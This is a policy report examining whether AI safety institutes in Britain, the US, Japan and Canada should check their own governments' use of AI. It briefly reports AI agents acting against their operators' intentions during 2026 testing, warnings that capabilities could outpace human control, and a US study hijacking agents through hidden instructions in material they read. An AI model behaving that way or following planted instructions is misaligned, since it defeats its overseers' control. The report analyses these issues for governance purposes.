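# Should national AI safety institutes oversee their own governments' use of AI?

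## AI safety institutes and the AI that governments use

An AI safety institute is a government body that studies and tests advanced AI. Its staff work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten countries besides the UK now have similar bodies, often started with British help. The British institute has since been renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American and Canadian bodies share the acronym CAISI and several others go by AISI, so this report calls them the UK institute, the US centre, and the Japanese, Canadian and Australian institutes.

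The governments that pay for AI safety institutes also use AI heavily. Officials draft advice with it, welfare departments use it to pick out claims for investigation, and police forces use it to find faces in a crowd. Somebody has to check that use. The institutes are an obvious candidate because they employ many of the people in government who understand the technology best, although their founders intended them for a different job.

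### Why the founders chose research over regulation

The UK institute grew out of the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Ministers presented it as the next step after the Frontier AI Taskforce, a smaller body that already existed. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic safety research, and to pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

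They also explained why the state should evaluate advanced AI. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, most of that work happened inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as those related to weapons, required secret knowledge that only governments have.

The central activity was therefore model evaluation, which means testing a model itself for what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The UK government listed four early priorities:

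- capabilities that could help someone launch a cyberattack or acquire a weapon;
- effects on society, including biased outputs and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's safeguards, tested in part by attacking them;
- signs that a system could escape human control, such as a capacity to deceive its operators.

Ministers stated that the institute was "not a regulator". It would supply evidence, and others would decide how to use it. It would not declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions to release a model. This was partly because ministers accepted that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do or show that its safeguards work. A safety certificate based on such tests would give more assurance than they could support.

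The Americans reached the same position for slightly different reasons. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, explained them in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a public interview hosted by CSIS, a Washington think tank. She argued that frontier models were so new and changed so quickly that her staff had to be nimble, which was why the institute focused on research and had no regulatory powers. Existing regulators already had authority over uses of AI in lending or hiring, so her institute would study the underlying models. She also relied on companies' cooperation. The leading developers had committed to working with her on tests before release, and she thought they had good commercial reasons to want safe products.

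Such cooperation can lapse. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading developers to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days.

All of this reasoning concerns companies that build models. The British founding paper mentioned government's own use of AI mainly as a future benefit. The health service was testing AI to find breast cancer sooner, and police officers were to gain more time for tackling crime. The paper also suggested that the institute might give parts of government the technical support they needed to understand and respond to AI systems, which was the closest it came to giving the institute a role in that use. None of the institute's three functions was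 to check what a department did with AI. The emphasis has changed little since. The AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation in the heart of government, and its stated purpose is to inform governments about the risks of advanced AI.

### What public servants do with AI in 2026

*The Alternative People Survey 2026* (2026), which the London think tank Re:State ran with the magazine *Civil Service World* and the research firm Public First, drew 1,747 responses from British civil servants and found that the share using AI had risen from 30 to 82 per cent in a year. Among users, 62 per cent now rely only on tools their employer supplies, up from 41 per cent, according to Re:State's *Why we should listen to the civil servants* (2026), and 83 per cent say that AI saves them time. The survey is not an official count, and keen users may have been more likely to respond, but it is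 hard to attribute such a large rise to who answered.

American figures are lower and a little older. In *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, an analysis of Gallup polling, Makridis reports that 43 per cent of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, and 21 per cent used it daily or several times a week. In the private sector, 25 per cent used it that often. By August 2026, Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker put such frequent use at 32 per cent among all US employees, so the public-sector rate has probably risen too. The British and American surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the gap between their figures is not a reliable measure of a difference in adoption.

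Rules for governments' use of AI, and staff trust in the tools, lag behind that use. *Using it, not trusting it* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports on a survey of 130 public-sector staff in Scotland who used AI tools routinely. They rated their trust in the tools at an average of 4.5 out of 10 and found the rules unclear in many places. Early in 2026, Australia's welfare-policy department published a table showing its progress against the central rules on AI. Most entries were marked "In development", with due dates as late as December, according to the *Department of Social Services* page on APS AI Tracker, an independent site that uses a language model to summarise changes in departments' statements about AI.

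"Government use of AI" covers systems with very different consequences. Three examples mark out the range.

The most common kind of AI that governments use is a chat assistant for all staff. Japan's Digital Agency provides one called Gennai, and in August and September 2026 it surveyed 6,439 officials across the ministries. Of those who used Gennai at least once a week, 71.7 per cent were satisfied, and the agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours per person per week, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026). AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) reports that 31.2 per cent of respondents used it rarely or never. These figures reflect staff opinion and do not measure how often the tool is wrong. Such an assistant usually affects the public only indirectly, because an official reads its draft before acting on it. Australia's education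 department, which offers Microsoft's Copilot Chat to all its staff, says in its AI statement, rewritten in April 2026, that staff make all decisions. The rewrite dropped an earlier promise that the public would not deal with a chatbot, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*.

A system that ranks benefit claims for checking affects citizens much more directly. Developers typically train a statistical model on past claims that investigators found to be right or wrong. The model scores each new claim, and investigators check the claims with the highest scores. A person still makes the decision, but the score determines whose payment is delayed and who has to produce more documents. If past investigators looked harder at one group of claimants, the model can learn to give that group higher scores.

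Australians have a particular reason to worry about automation in welfare. Under the unlawful robodebt scheme, the government used automated tax office data to accuse benefit recipients of debts they did not owe. The scheme relied on simple income averaging, not advanced AI, but it still shapes the Australian debate. According to The Queenslander's *Burnout warning as AI rolled out for public servants* (2026), the public service union told a federal inquiry in October 2026 that 98 per cent of those at a 400-person meeting wanted a pause on automated decision-making in complex cases until the government had a clear and mandatory framework.

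The third example is live facial recognition, which several British police forces use. A camera scans a crowd, software compares each face with a watchlist, and an officer decides whether to stop a person it has matched. A false match can lead police to question an innocent passer-by. The stakes are higher still with defence tools, which are also harder for outsiders to see. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) estimates that the US Department of Defense accounts for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, and warns that automated processes in military settings could escalate a conflict.

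Model evaluation answers only some of the questions these systems raise. The rest fall under deployment assurance, which checks whether a particular AI system, used by a particular agency for a particular purpose, is lawful, accurate, fair, secure and open to challenge. Ikini Frape, a union delegate at the Australian inquiry, asked whether staff and customers would be able to understand how a decision was made, who would be responsible for a mistake, and how a customer could get it corrected. An evaluator who examines only the model cannot answer any of these questions.

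### Five strengths of oversight

Oversight means checking another body's conduct and having some way to get it changed. That can range from publishing an opinion to ordering the body to stop. People who agree that a government's AI needs "oversight" often have different strengths of oversight in mind, so it helps to separate five.

- Advise. The overseer gives its view, and the recipient is free to ignore it. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to build their next models. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, in an exchange that Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, transcribed.
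- Test. The overseer examines the system itself and reports what it finds. The UK institute does this with leading models before their release, and the company still decides whether to release them.
- Approve before use. The agency may not start until the overseer agrees. A welfare department might, for example, have to wait until a central office has accepted its impact assessment, a structured record of what the system could do to people and how the department will handle the risks.
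- Audit afterwards. The overseer looks back at a system in operation. A national audit office, which reports to the legislature, could draw a sample of the claims that a model flagged last year and publish how many of the flags were mistaken.
- Sanction. The overseer can impose a consequence. A privacy regulator might order a police force to switch off a face-matching tool and delete the images it has collected.

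The list runs roughly from weak to strong, but a body can take on a stronger role without first holding the weaker ones. An auditor may have no power to stop anything and still cause a minister more trouble than an adviser would, because the audit findings go to the legislature. Approval comes before a system is used, so it can prevent harm but has to rely on forecasts. An audit comes later and can examine real cases, though too late to protect the people in them.

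The institutes' founders equipped them for the first two strengths. A government would have to deliberately decide to move its institute to any of the other three, and would often need new legislation to do so.

### Helping agencies and holding them to account

Debate about the institutes tends to confuse whether an institute should help government agencies use AI well with whether it should hold them to account for how they use it.

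The case for helping government agencies use AI is strong. Makridis cites a 2023 warning from the US Government Accountability Office of a "severe shortage of digital expertise" in the federal government. The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff. Reboot Democracy's *From Curiosity to Capability*, which draws on the training of 250,000 American public servants, reports that public servants need to see how AI fits their own jobs, learn to use it, and know what the rules allow. Vaintrob argues that steady adoption now is less dangerous than delay, because an agency that puts off AI for years may adopt it in a rush during a crisis, with less testing and fewer people who understand it. She recommends more technical talent inside government and testing before deployment wherever the stakes are high, and she warns that agencies will drop safeguards that are too burdensome to follow.

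This help need not come from an institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a wider role for the UK institute, including work on the standards that outside testing firms must meet before government hires them. But they think it should not lead the public sector's adoption of AI, because its technical staff are its most important asset and the work would spread them too thin.

Holding agencies to account requires a different relationship from advising them. An adviser works best when a department brings it problems early and in confidence. An overseer must be able to publish findings that the department would rather keep quiet, and a department that expects this will be more careful about what it shares. A body that does both jobs also risks self-review, which means judging work for which it, its minister or its parent department is responsible. This would happen if an institute helped to design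 a claims-ranking system and later reported on whether the system was fair.

Such overlaps can arise without bad intent. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's AI adviser and the UK institute's chief technology officer. As adviser, she supported work on AI across the public sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The two jobs were largely compatible because the institute was not responsible for checking departments. If ministers had given it that responsibility, one of its most senior people would have been judging a programme she had advised on.

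So a government can use its institute's help and still have another body check its AI, or it can have the institute do part of the checking, such as technical tests, and leave the verdict to another body. Anyone who assigns this work or judges an existing arrangement must decide who checks the government's own AI, how strong that check should be, and what part, if any, the institute should play.

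The analysis should start with each institute's mandate, the tasks and powers it has from statute, executive decision or ministerial announcement, because a role that looks natural on paper may be one the institute cannot lawfully or practically perform. The British and American mandates are the oldest, and those of Japan, Canada and Australia show other ways to set the limits. The next step is to decide whether the model or the public service built on it needs checking, since the two require different skills and access. It makes sense to test whether a candidate overseer is independent enough of the government it would check, and to choose between binding rules and advice, only after these steps. Auditors, privacy regulators and courts come next because they already hold some of the missing powers. The last step is to divide the work among all these bodies and consider how each possible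 arrangement would fail.

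## Reading the mandate: the United Kingdom and the United States

An institute's mandate is rarely set out in one document. A minister announces the institute, a later minister renames it, an agreement with another agency adds new work, and the institute's website may be a year out of date. Asking the same six questions about each institute, in the same order, makes it easier to see what has changed and what remains unsettled.

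1. What is its legal basis? A power in statute lasts until the legislature repeals it. If a minister created the body by announcement, the next minister can enlarge, shrink or close it in the same way.
2. Which department is its parent? The parent usually sets the budget and answers for the body in the legislature. A body with no legal powers of its own may also have to borrow its parent's authority. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, attributes the early success of Britain's Government Digital Service, which modernised online public services, to the Cabinet Office's ability to push reluctant departments into cooperating.
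3. What are its budget and staff? These show how much work it could take on, and of what kind. People who are good at breaking a model's safeguards may know nothing about benefits law.
4. What does it test? The object may be a model or a public service that uses one, and the tests may cover some harms and ignore others.
5. What may it require of companies? A body that cannot demand access sees only what developers agree to show it, which limits what it can tell a department that wants to buy their products.
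6. What may it require of other agencies? The verbs are a good guide: "supports", "advises" and "coordinates" put no duty on an agency, while a right to inspect, approve or stop something does. That duty may be in a separate instruction addressed to agencies, so it is worth looking beyond the institute's own papers.

### The UK institute

The UK institute's mandate comes from ministerial decisions. The government set out the institute's tasks in a policy paper that the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament in November 2023. Such a paper states ministers' intentions and gives nobody new legal powers. Ministers also wrote that the institute would adjust its activities within its overall mission, which left their successors free to change its work without a vote.

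The next government did so in February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and not on bias or freedom of speech. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the policy database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, instead dates the change to January 2025 and describes the mandate as broader because it added AI-enabled cyber threats and hostile uses of AI. That is accurate for the security work, but the mandate became narrower on whether welfare or policing systems treat people fairly.

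The institute's mandate has narrowed since the 2023 paper. Ministers had planned evaluations of privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, some of them using usage data and incident reports after a system was in use. They had also suggested that the institute might develop techniques to find bias in training data and methods to verify that a system complied with regulation. This was the part of the original mandate closest to deployment assurance. In 2026, the AI Security Institute listed examples of its research areas, which were cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (how reliably a system behaves as intended), control, autonomy, influence over people, and society's resilience. Some of these concern effects on the public, but none is about whether a system treats one group of people worse than another.

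The institute's parent department changed in July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute all moved to the Cabinet Office. Ball, writing a week later, placed the institute under a new Number 10 unit, and the institute's web page for a letter published on 30 November still named the abolished department in its footer. The Cabinet Office is the more likely parent department, because its fact sheet is the formal record of the change and because the Cabinet Office issued the AI minister's September statement on the institute's work.

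One department therefore now houses the institute and leads the spread of AI through the civil service. The Government Digital Service moved to the enlarged culture department. So did the government's AI incubator, a team that builds AI tools, according to Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of the digital service whom Ball cites. The business department also has a share of AI policy, so responsibility for AI in British government is split among at least three departments.

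Before the move, the institute reported funding of £66 million a year and priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It recruits technical staff from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories, and policy staff from Number 10, the national security community and start-ups. These are sensible places to find people who can test a frontier model, but to check a claims-ranking system, the institute would also need people who understand welfare law, casework and the department's data.

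The institute tests leading models before and after their release. In results published in May 2026, for example, it found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. A department deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its network would want to know this, but it could not learn from the result whether the agent suits the job.

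The institute cannot require anything of companies. The founding paper put the exchange of information with them "on a voluntary basis", so the testers had no legal remedy when they lost access to new models in September 2026. The journalist Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a statutory power of access among the gaps in the British system.

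The institute also cannot require anything of other agencies. The founding paper said the institute would give government up-to-date information from the frontier of AI development and might also offer technical support. It did not require departments to submit systems for testing, answer the institute's questions or act on its advice.

### The September statement and the November letter

Two documents from the autumn of 2026 show how ministers use the institute under the new arrangement.

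The first is *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September by Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI. It responded to a series of incidents over the summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, had done things their operators did not intend. The incidents happened during testing or development at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself. Narayan concluded that existing security measures, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them, but that controls would have to improve as models did.

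He promised to consider whether Britain's cyber-security rules should say more about autonomous AI. Any changes might go into the Cyber Assessment Framework, a forthcoming statutory code of practice, or technical guidance from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security. The institute would "provide evidence and technical expertise" for this work.

This is the closest the statement comes to giving the institute a role in the government's own use of AI. Departments already assess their important systems against the Cyber Assessment Framework, so evidence from the institute could eventually change how they have to secure an AI agent. But other bodies will write the rules and check compliance, and the rules will cover security, not whether an agent gives claimants correct answers or whether claimants can challenge those answers. Narayan also announced £115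 million for two programmes. One will build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but he did not assign it to the institute.

Three days earlier, in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had asked him whether voluntary commitments from frontier companies were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In his statement, he announced no new power for the institute to demand access to models.

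The second document is the letter of 29 November from the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, about companies' use of AI to build their next models. In the passages that Byrne transcribed, the directors wrote that there was evidence this use was speeding up development. Although they "remain highly uncertain", they believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems.

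Burnham responded with four principles for international talks: human control at every level, transparency about risks, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He applied the second and third to developers, who would have to report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risk. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter, also deals with AI companies' research and the evidence that governments would need to follow it.

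Government departments came up mainly as targets of cyberattacks. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times reports that he saw evidence of AI assistance in an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before.

The directors' warning is relevant to departments as users of AI because, if safety methods have significant limitations, a department that deploys an agent built on a frontier model inherits them. Neither the passages Burnham quoted nor his four principles include this point or any request that departments act on it.

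The letter does show that the institute can get advice to the Prime Minister and see him act on it within a day. Few technical bodies have such access, which would be valuable if the institute found a serious fault in a model that departments use. But the letter Burnham chose to publish was about private companies. A letter about a failing system in one of his own departments would be a harder test, which the institute has not yet faced in public.

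### The US centre

The American body has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The third name followed an executive order from President Trump that renamed AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA managers pressing staff to change the agency's communications and digital systems to comply. By 24 November 2026, when the centre released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Tracing its mandate requires searching under all three names and reading "SI" in recent federal documents as AI.

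The American centre rests on executive authority, as its British counterpart does. The Commerce Secretary gave it its present form, and many of its tasks come from *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 recommended actions that the White House released in July 2025. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. NIST has long written technical standards that others choose to adopt, and the centre works in much the same way.

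The centre's budget and headcount are harder to establish, because its official description gives neither. A wiki entry, *US AI Safety Institute*, reports an initial budget of $10 million in March 2024. The source is weak and the figure is old, so it would be unwise to compare it directly with the British £66 million. Anyone proposing to give the centre more work should first ask the Commerce Department for current numbers.

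NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's official duties. The centre is to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial systems. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It compares American and foreign systems and looks for hidden backdoors in foreign ones. It also represents American interests abroad against regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In a March briefing to its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed supporting AI adoption throughout the economy first among the centre's focus areas.

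In one such project, the centre built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. Its staff then studied whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent working in it, for instance by hiding instructions in material the agent reads. To find stronger attacks, they built a system that tries many versions, keeps the ones that work best and develops them further. They found that standard security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. This matters to any agency considering whether to let an assistant read its staff's email. However, the test measures resistance in a simulated office, and an agency's real permissions, files and procedures may be quite different.

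The AI Action Plan also gives NIST and the centre tasks related to the government's own use of AI. The centre is to develop the science of evaluating models and publish guidelines so that federal agencies can "conduct their own evaluations". The agencies are responsible for those evaluations and any decisions that follow. By March 2026 the centre had issued a draft on automated evaluations and publications on statistical methods and on monitoring AI after deployment.

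The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI. Within six months in 2025, both governments had thus made some of the social effects of AI less central to their technical bodies' work. An official who expects either body to check a benefits system for discrimination should look for a specific instruction to do so, because that task can no longer be inferred from the general mandate.

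The centre's access to companies depends on agreements that the companies choose to sign. By June 2026 it had new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before and after release as well as joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Government and companies had also renegotiated earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions. NIST's briefing describes what such an agreement can provide:

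- privileged access to models before and after deployment;
- a waiver of the developer's terms of service, so that testers may try to defeat its safeguards;
- confidential sharing of results, to improve safeguards and testing methods.

Confidentiality helps persuade companies to take part, but it also means that an agency buying one of these models may not learn everything the government's own testers know about it.

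The centre's role with other agencies is mainly to coordinate. It chairs a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, whose members come from the homeland security, energy and defence departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They pool expertise to evaluate models and share the findings with others in the national security community. The taskforce does not inspect its members' own use of AI.

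### The agreement with the General Services Administration

The centre's most direct link to the government's own use of AI is a memorandum of understanding it signed in March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs central purchasing and shared services for the federal government. The agreement concerns USAi, a secure platform where agencies can try generative AI models from different suppliers and get help buying them.

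Under the agreement, the centre gives GSA tools and advice on method. According to GSA, this will help it "select and interpret benchmarks", the standard sets of tasks on which evaluators score and compare models. GSA chooses the benchmarks, but the centre's advice gives it real influence, since a buyer who picks a benchmark of general knowledge may miss a model's weakness at summarising case files. Neither agency's announcement requires GSA to accept the advice or explain why it has not.

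GSA and its partner agencies then test models on the platform. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists performance, security and functionality "within real-world user workflows". An evaluator might, for example, ask a model to do a federal office's routine drafting and assess the results. This goes further than ordinary model evaluation because it includes the user's task, but it does not go as far as deployment assurance. The announcements do not mention whether a use is lawful, whether it treats members of the public fairly, or how someone can contest the result.

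The two agencies also plan guidelines and checklists for assessing AI systems before deployment, and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. An agency could apply these to its own mission without sending anything to a central body.

Under the agreement, GSA runs the central purchasing and each agency decides what to adopt. Neither announcement sets a pass mark, lets the centre block a purchase, or requires an agency to report a poor result. The stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Good testing can serve that goal, since an agency that knows a product's weaknesses can avoid an expensive mistake. But nobody in the arrangement has the job of telling an agency not to use AI for a particular purpose.

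At about the same time, GSA published a draft contract clause, separate from the agreement with the centre, that would give the government rights to evaluate suppliers' AI systems for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and other factors. The clause would give the government more power over suppliers but would not make agencies accountable for their own use of AI. Another part of the draft would make it harder for suppliers to restrict that use. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that suppliers would have to accept that the government could use their technology for "any lawful Government purpose".

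Nine months after the agreement, there is little public evidence to judge it by. NIST's list of the centre's news up to early December 2026 includes assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, joint work with the UK institute, and drafts on evaluation and incident response, but no results from USAi. When FedScoop asked GSA in March what criteria the evaluations would use and whether it planned to make them public, a spokesman did not respond. The two agencies may well have tested models and used the results privately, but outsiders cannot tell whether any test has changed what an agency bought or how it used a product.

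### Which duties are service and which are oversight

Almost everything the two bodies do about their own governments' use of AI is a service to agencies. The table sorts their main duties by what each leaves an agency free to do.

| Body | Duty | What the agency may still do | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Give parts of government technical support | Decline it | Service |
| UK institute | Supply evidence for cyber-security rules | Respond to whatever rules others make | Service to those who write the rules |
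| US centre | Publish guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | Run and judge its own tests | Service |
| US centre | Help GSA choose benchmarks and test models on USAi | Buy and use what it likes, within other rules | Service |
| US centre | Chair the national security testing taskforce | Keep control of its own systems | Coordination |
| US centre | Assess the adoption of foreign AI systems | Carry on, unless someone else intervenes | Possibly weak oversight |

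Only the last row is in doubt. The duty is written as research into international competition and does not single out federal agencies. If an agency began to use a Chinese model, though, the centre could in principle examine that choice and publish its findings, and published criticism is a weak form of oversight. The duty would not cover an American model that an agency used badly.

In its work on USAi, the centre examines a supplier's product on behalf of the customer, though this may look more like oversight because the testing happens inside government. If a model scores well and an agency then uses it to reject disability claims without a proper review, the agreement gives the centre no way to find out.

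Either government could change this, but the method would depend on the institute's parent department. The UK institute is now in the Cabinet Office, close to the Prime Minister, who could ask it to examine departments' AI systems and tell his ministers to cooperate. This might not need legislation, but it would last only as long as he or his successors wanted it. The US centre is inside one agency of the Commerce Department, and the Commerce Secretary does not run the other departments. The White House would have to order those departments to let the centre inspect their AI systems, or Congress would have to pass a law.

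## Reading the mandate: Japan, Canada and Australia

Japan, Canada and Australia each have a central digital authority that sets rules for how other agencies use technology: the Digital Agency in Japan, the Treasury Board Secretariat in Canada, and the Digital Transformation Agency in Australia. These authorities bear on the last of the six questions, what an institute may require of other agencies. An institute with no power over a ministry can still influence it if the authority puts the institute's advice into its own rules. Answering that question therefore requires reading the authority's documents as well as the institute's.

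### The Japanese institute

Ten ministries and five public research and technology bodies jointly set up the Japan AI Safety Institute in February 2024, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). It has no founding statute, but the government's 2024 innovation strategy then made it the central institution for AI safety in Japan.

Japan's institute has no single parent department. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists twelve ministries and agencies that now take part, including the National Police Agency and the defence, health and foreign ministries. The secretariat is part of the Innovation Platform Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director reviews its projects.

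This structure gives the institute contacts in many of the ministries that use AI, but it would make checking those ministries harder. The Digital Agency, for example, provides Gennai, the chat assistant for officials, and shares responsibility for the body that houses the institute. If the institute had to report on Gennai, it would be judging a product of one of its supervisors.

The institute is also small. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, some part-time, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The same report puts the US centre at about 60 people and the UK institute at about 200. The Japanese staff work in six teams, including one for international standards. Their executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings.

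The institute calls itself a virtual organisation and acknowledges its difficulties. Its member bodies have different rules for handling information, several layers of governance make it hard for staff to act quickly, and limits on public-service pay make it hard to recruit. These problems would matter more if the institute took on inspections, since an inspector needs access to a ministry's files and has to reach a finding while it is still useful.

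Japan's AI law, in full effect since 1 September 2025, promotes research on AI and its use. The law affected the institute indirectly, through the Basic Plan for AI that the cabinet adopted under it on 23 December 2025. In the institute's account, the plan called for a fundamental strengthening of the institute:

- an immediate increase in staff to about twice the current number;
- technical evaluation of AI models;
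- work to establish what risks AI actually poses.

All of this adds capacity, but nothing in that account gives the institute the right to demand a model from a developer or records from a ministry.

So far the institute has done more to develop testing methods than to test leading models itself. It has published guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In September 2025 it released a free software tool that companies can use to run such evaluations. It has also taken part in joint tests with other countries' institutes, and its working groups are trying out evaluation in healthcare and robotics. It still lists building its own capability to evaluate AI as a future task.

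The Japanese institute defines AI safety broadly, to include fairness, privacy and transparency as well as security. Its subject matter is therefore closer to deployment assurance than that of the British and American bodies, which have both moved away from questions of bias. This is partly because the Japanese institute has written most of its guides for businesses that develop, supply or use AI.

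Japan's AI Safety Institute cooperates with companies. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025, and about ten companies joined a task force to improve the evaluation tool. It also helps the economy ministry run the study group behind Japan's AI guidelines for business, which are voluntary.

### How the Japanese institute's advice reaches ministries

The institute has had a traceable influence on the Digital Agency (デジタル庁)'s separate rules for buying and using generative AI. The agency published a draft, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2025), in April 2025. Although it is titled a guideline, the agency labelled it "Normative", its term for documents that ministries must follow. The rules took effect that May for systems that generate text, except those that handle state secrets or sensitive security information, according to the agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドラインについて*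 (2025).

The institute took part in the discussions that led to these rules and proposed ways to deal with the risks of generative AI. The rules also draw on its published work. デジタル庁 (2025) lists the institute's guide to evaluating AI safety among the sources for the procurement checklist that officials use when they buy a system.

The agency proposed a revision in March 2026, set out in デジタル庁's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン充実に向けた改定案* (2026). The revision would update the checklist to match a newer version of the evaluation guide and add material from two more of the institute's publications, a manual for chief AI officers and a book on responding to AI incidents.

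The institute addressed its incident book, published in January 2026, mainly to businesses, but its advice could become a condition of government contracts. The book assumes that AI systems will sometimes go wrong, so it concentrates on limiting the damage. In March 2026 the Digital Agency proposed that ministries should be better able to observe how their systems behave. It also proposed a new procurement requirement that systems needing high reliability have measures to contain an incident quickly and recover from it. An official planning such a system would use the checklist to write the specification, and a supplier would then have to show how its product met the requirement.

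The Digital Agency controls each step of that process. In its proposal, it treats the institute's two newer publications as guidance for the general public or the private sector, and will take from them what it considers necessary. The agency decides the wording, and each ministry's chief AI officer makes the final judgement on a system's risk. Reports and requests for advice go to that officer, the agency's help desk or its advisory board.

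The advisory board does discuss the institute's work. According to the minutes of its 10 March meeting, デジタル庁's *第3回先進的AI利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026), the secretariat asked a member, Kitamura, to explain the incident book. He later told the board that the institute planned to publish a guide to evaluating AI agents the following year. The guide would fill a gap, because the proposed revision brings agents into the system of reporting and advice but sets no specific measures for them. An advisory board member can explain and recommend, but this falls well short of a right to examine a ministry's system.

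### The Canadian institute

The Canadian government launched its institute in November 2024, also without a founding statute. It put the institute in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners. The initial budget was C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The five-year total is less than the UK institute reported for a single year.

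*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's 2026 strategy, promises another C$50 million to help the institute track emerging risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". It gives no period for the spending, so it would be premature to conclude that the institute's annual budget has doubled.

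Most of the research takes place outside the institute's own office. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes two streams:

- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research funding body, pays for projects that academics propose. It announced ten short projects in June 2025. Two longer ones followed in November, on synthetic content in the justice system and on AI models' bias against dialects.
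- The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, runs projects that the government directs. These include work on detecting deepfakes, on the risks of autonomous agents, and on benchmarks for evaluating models.

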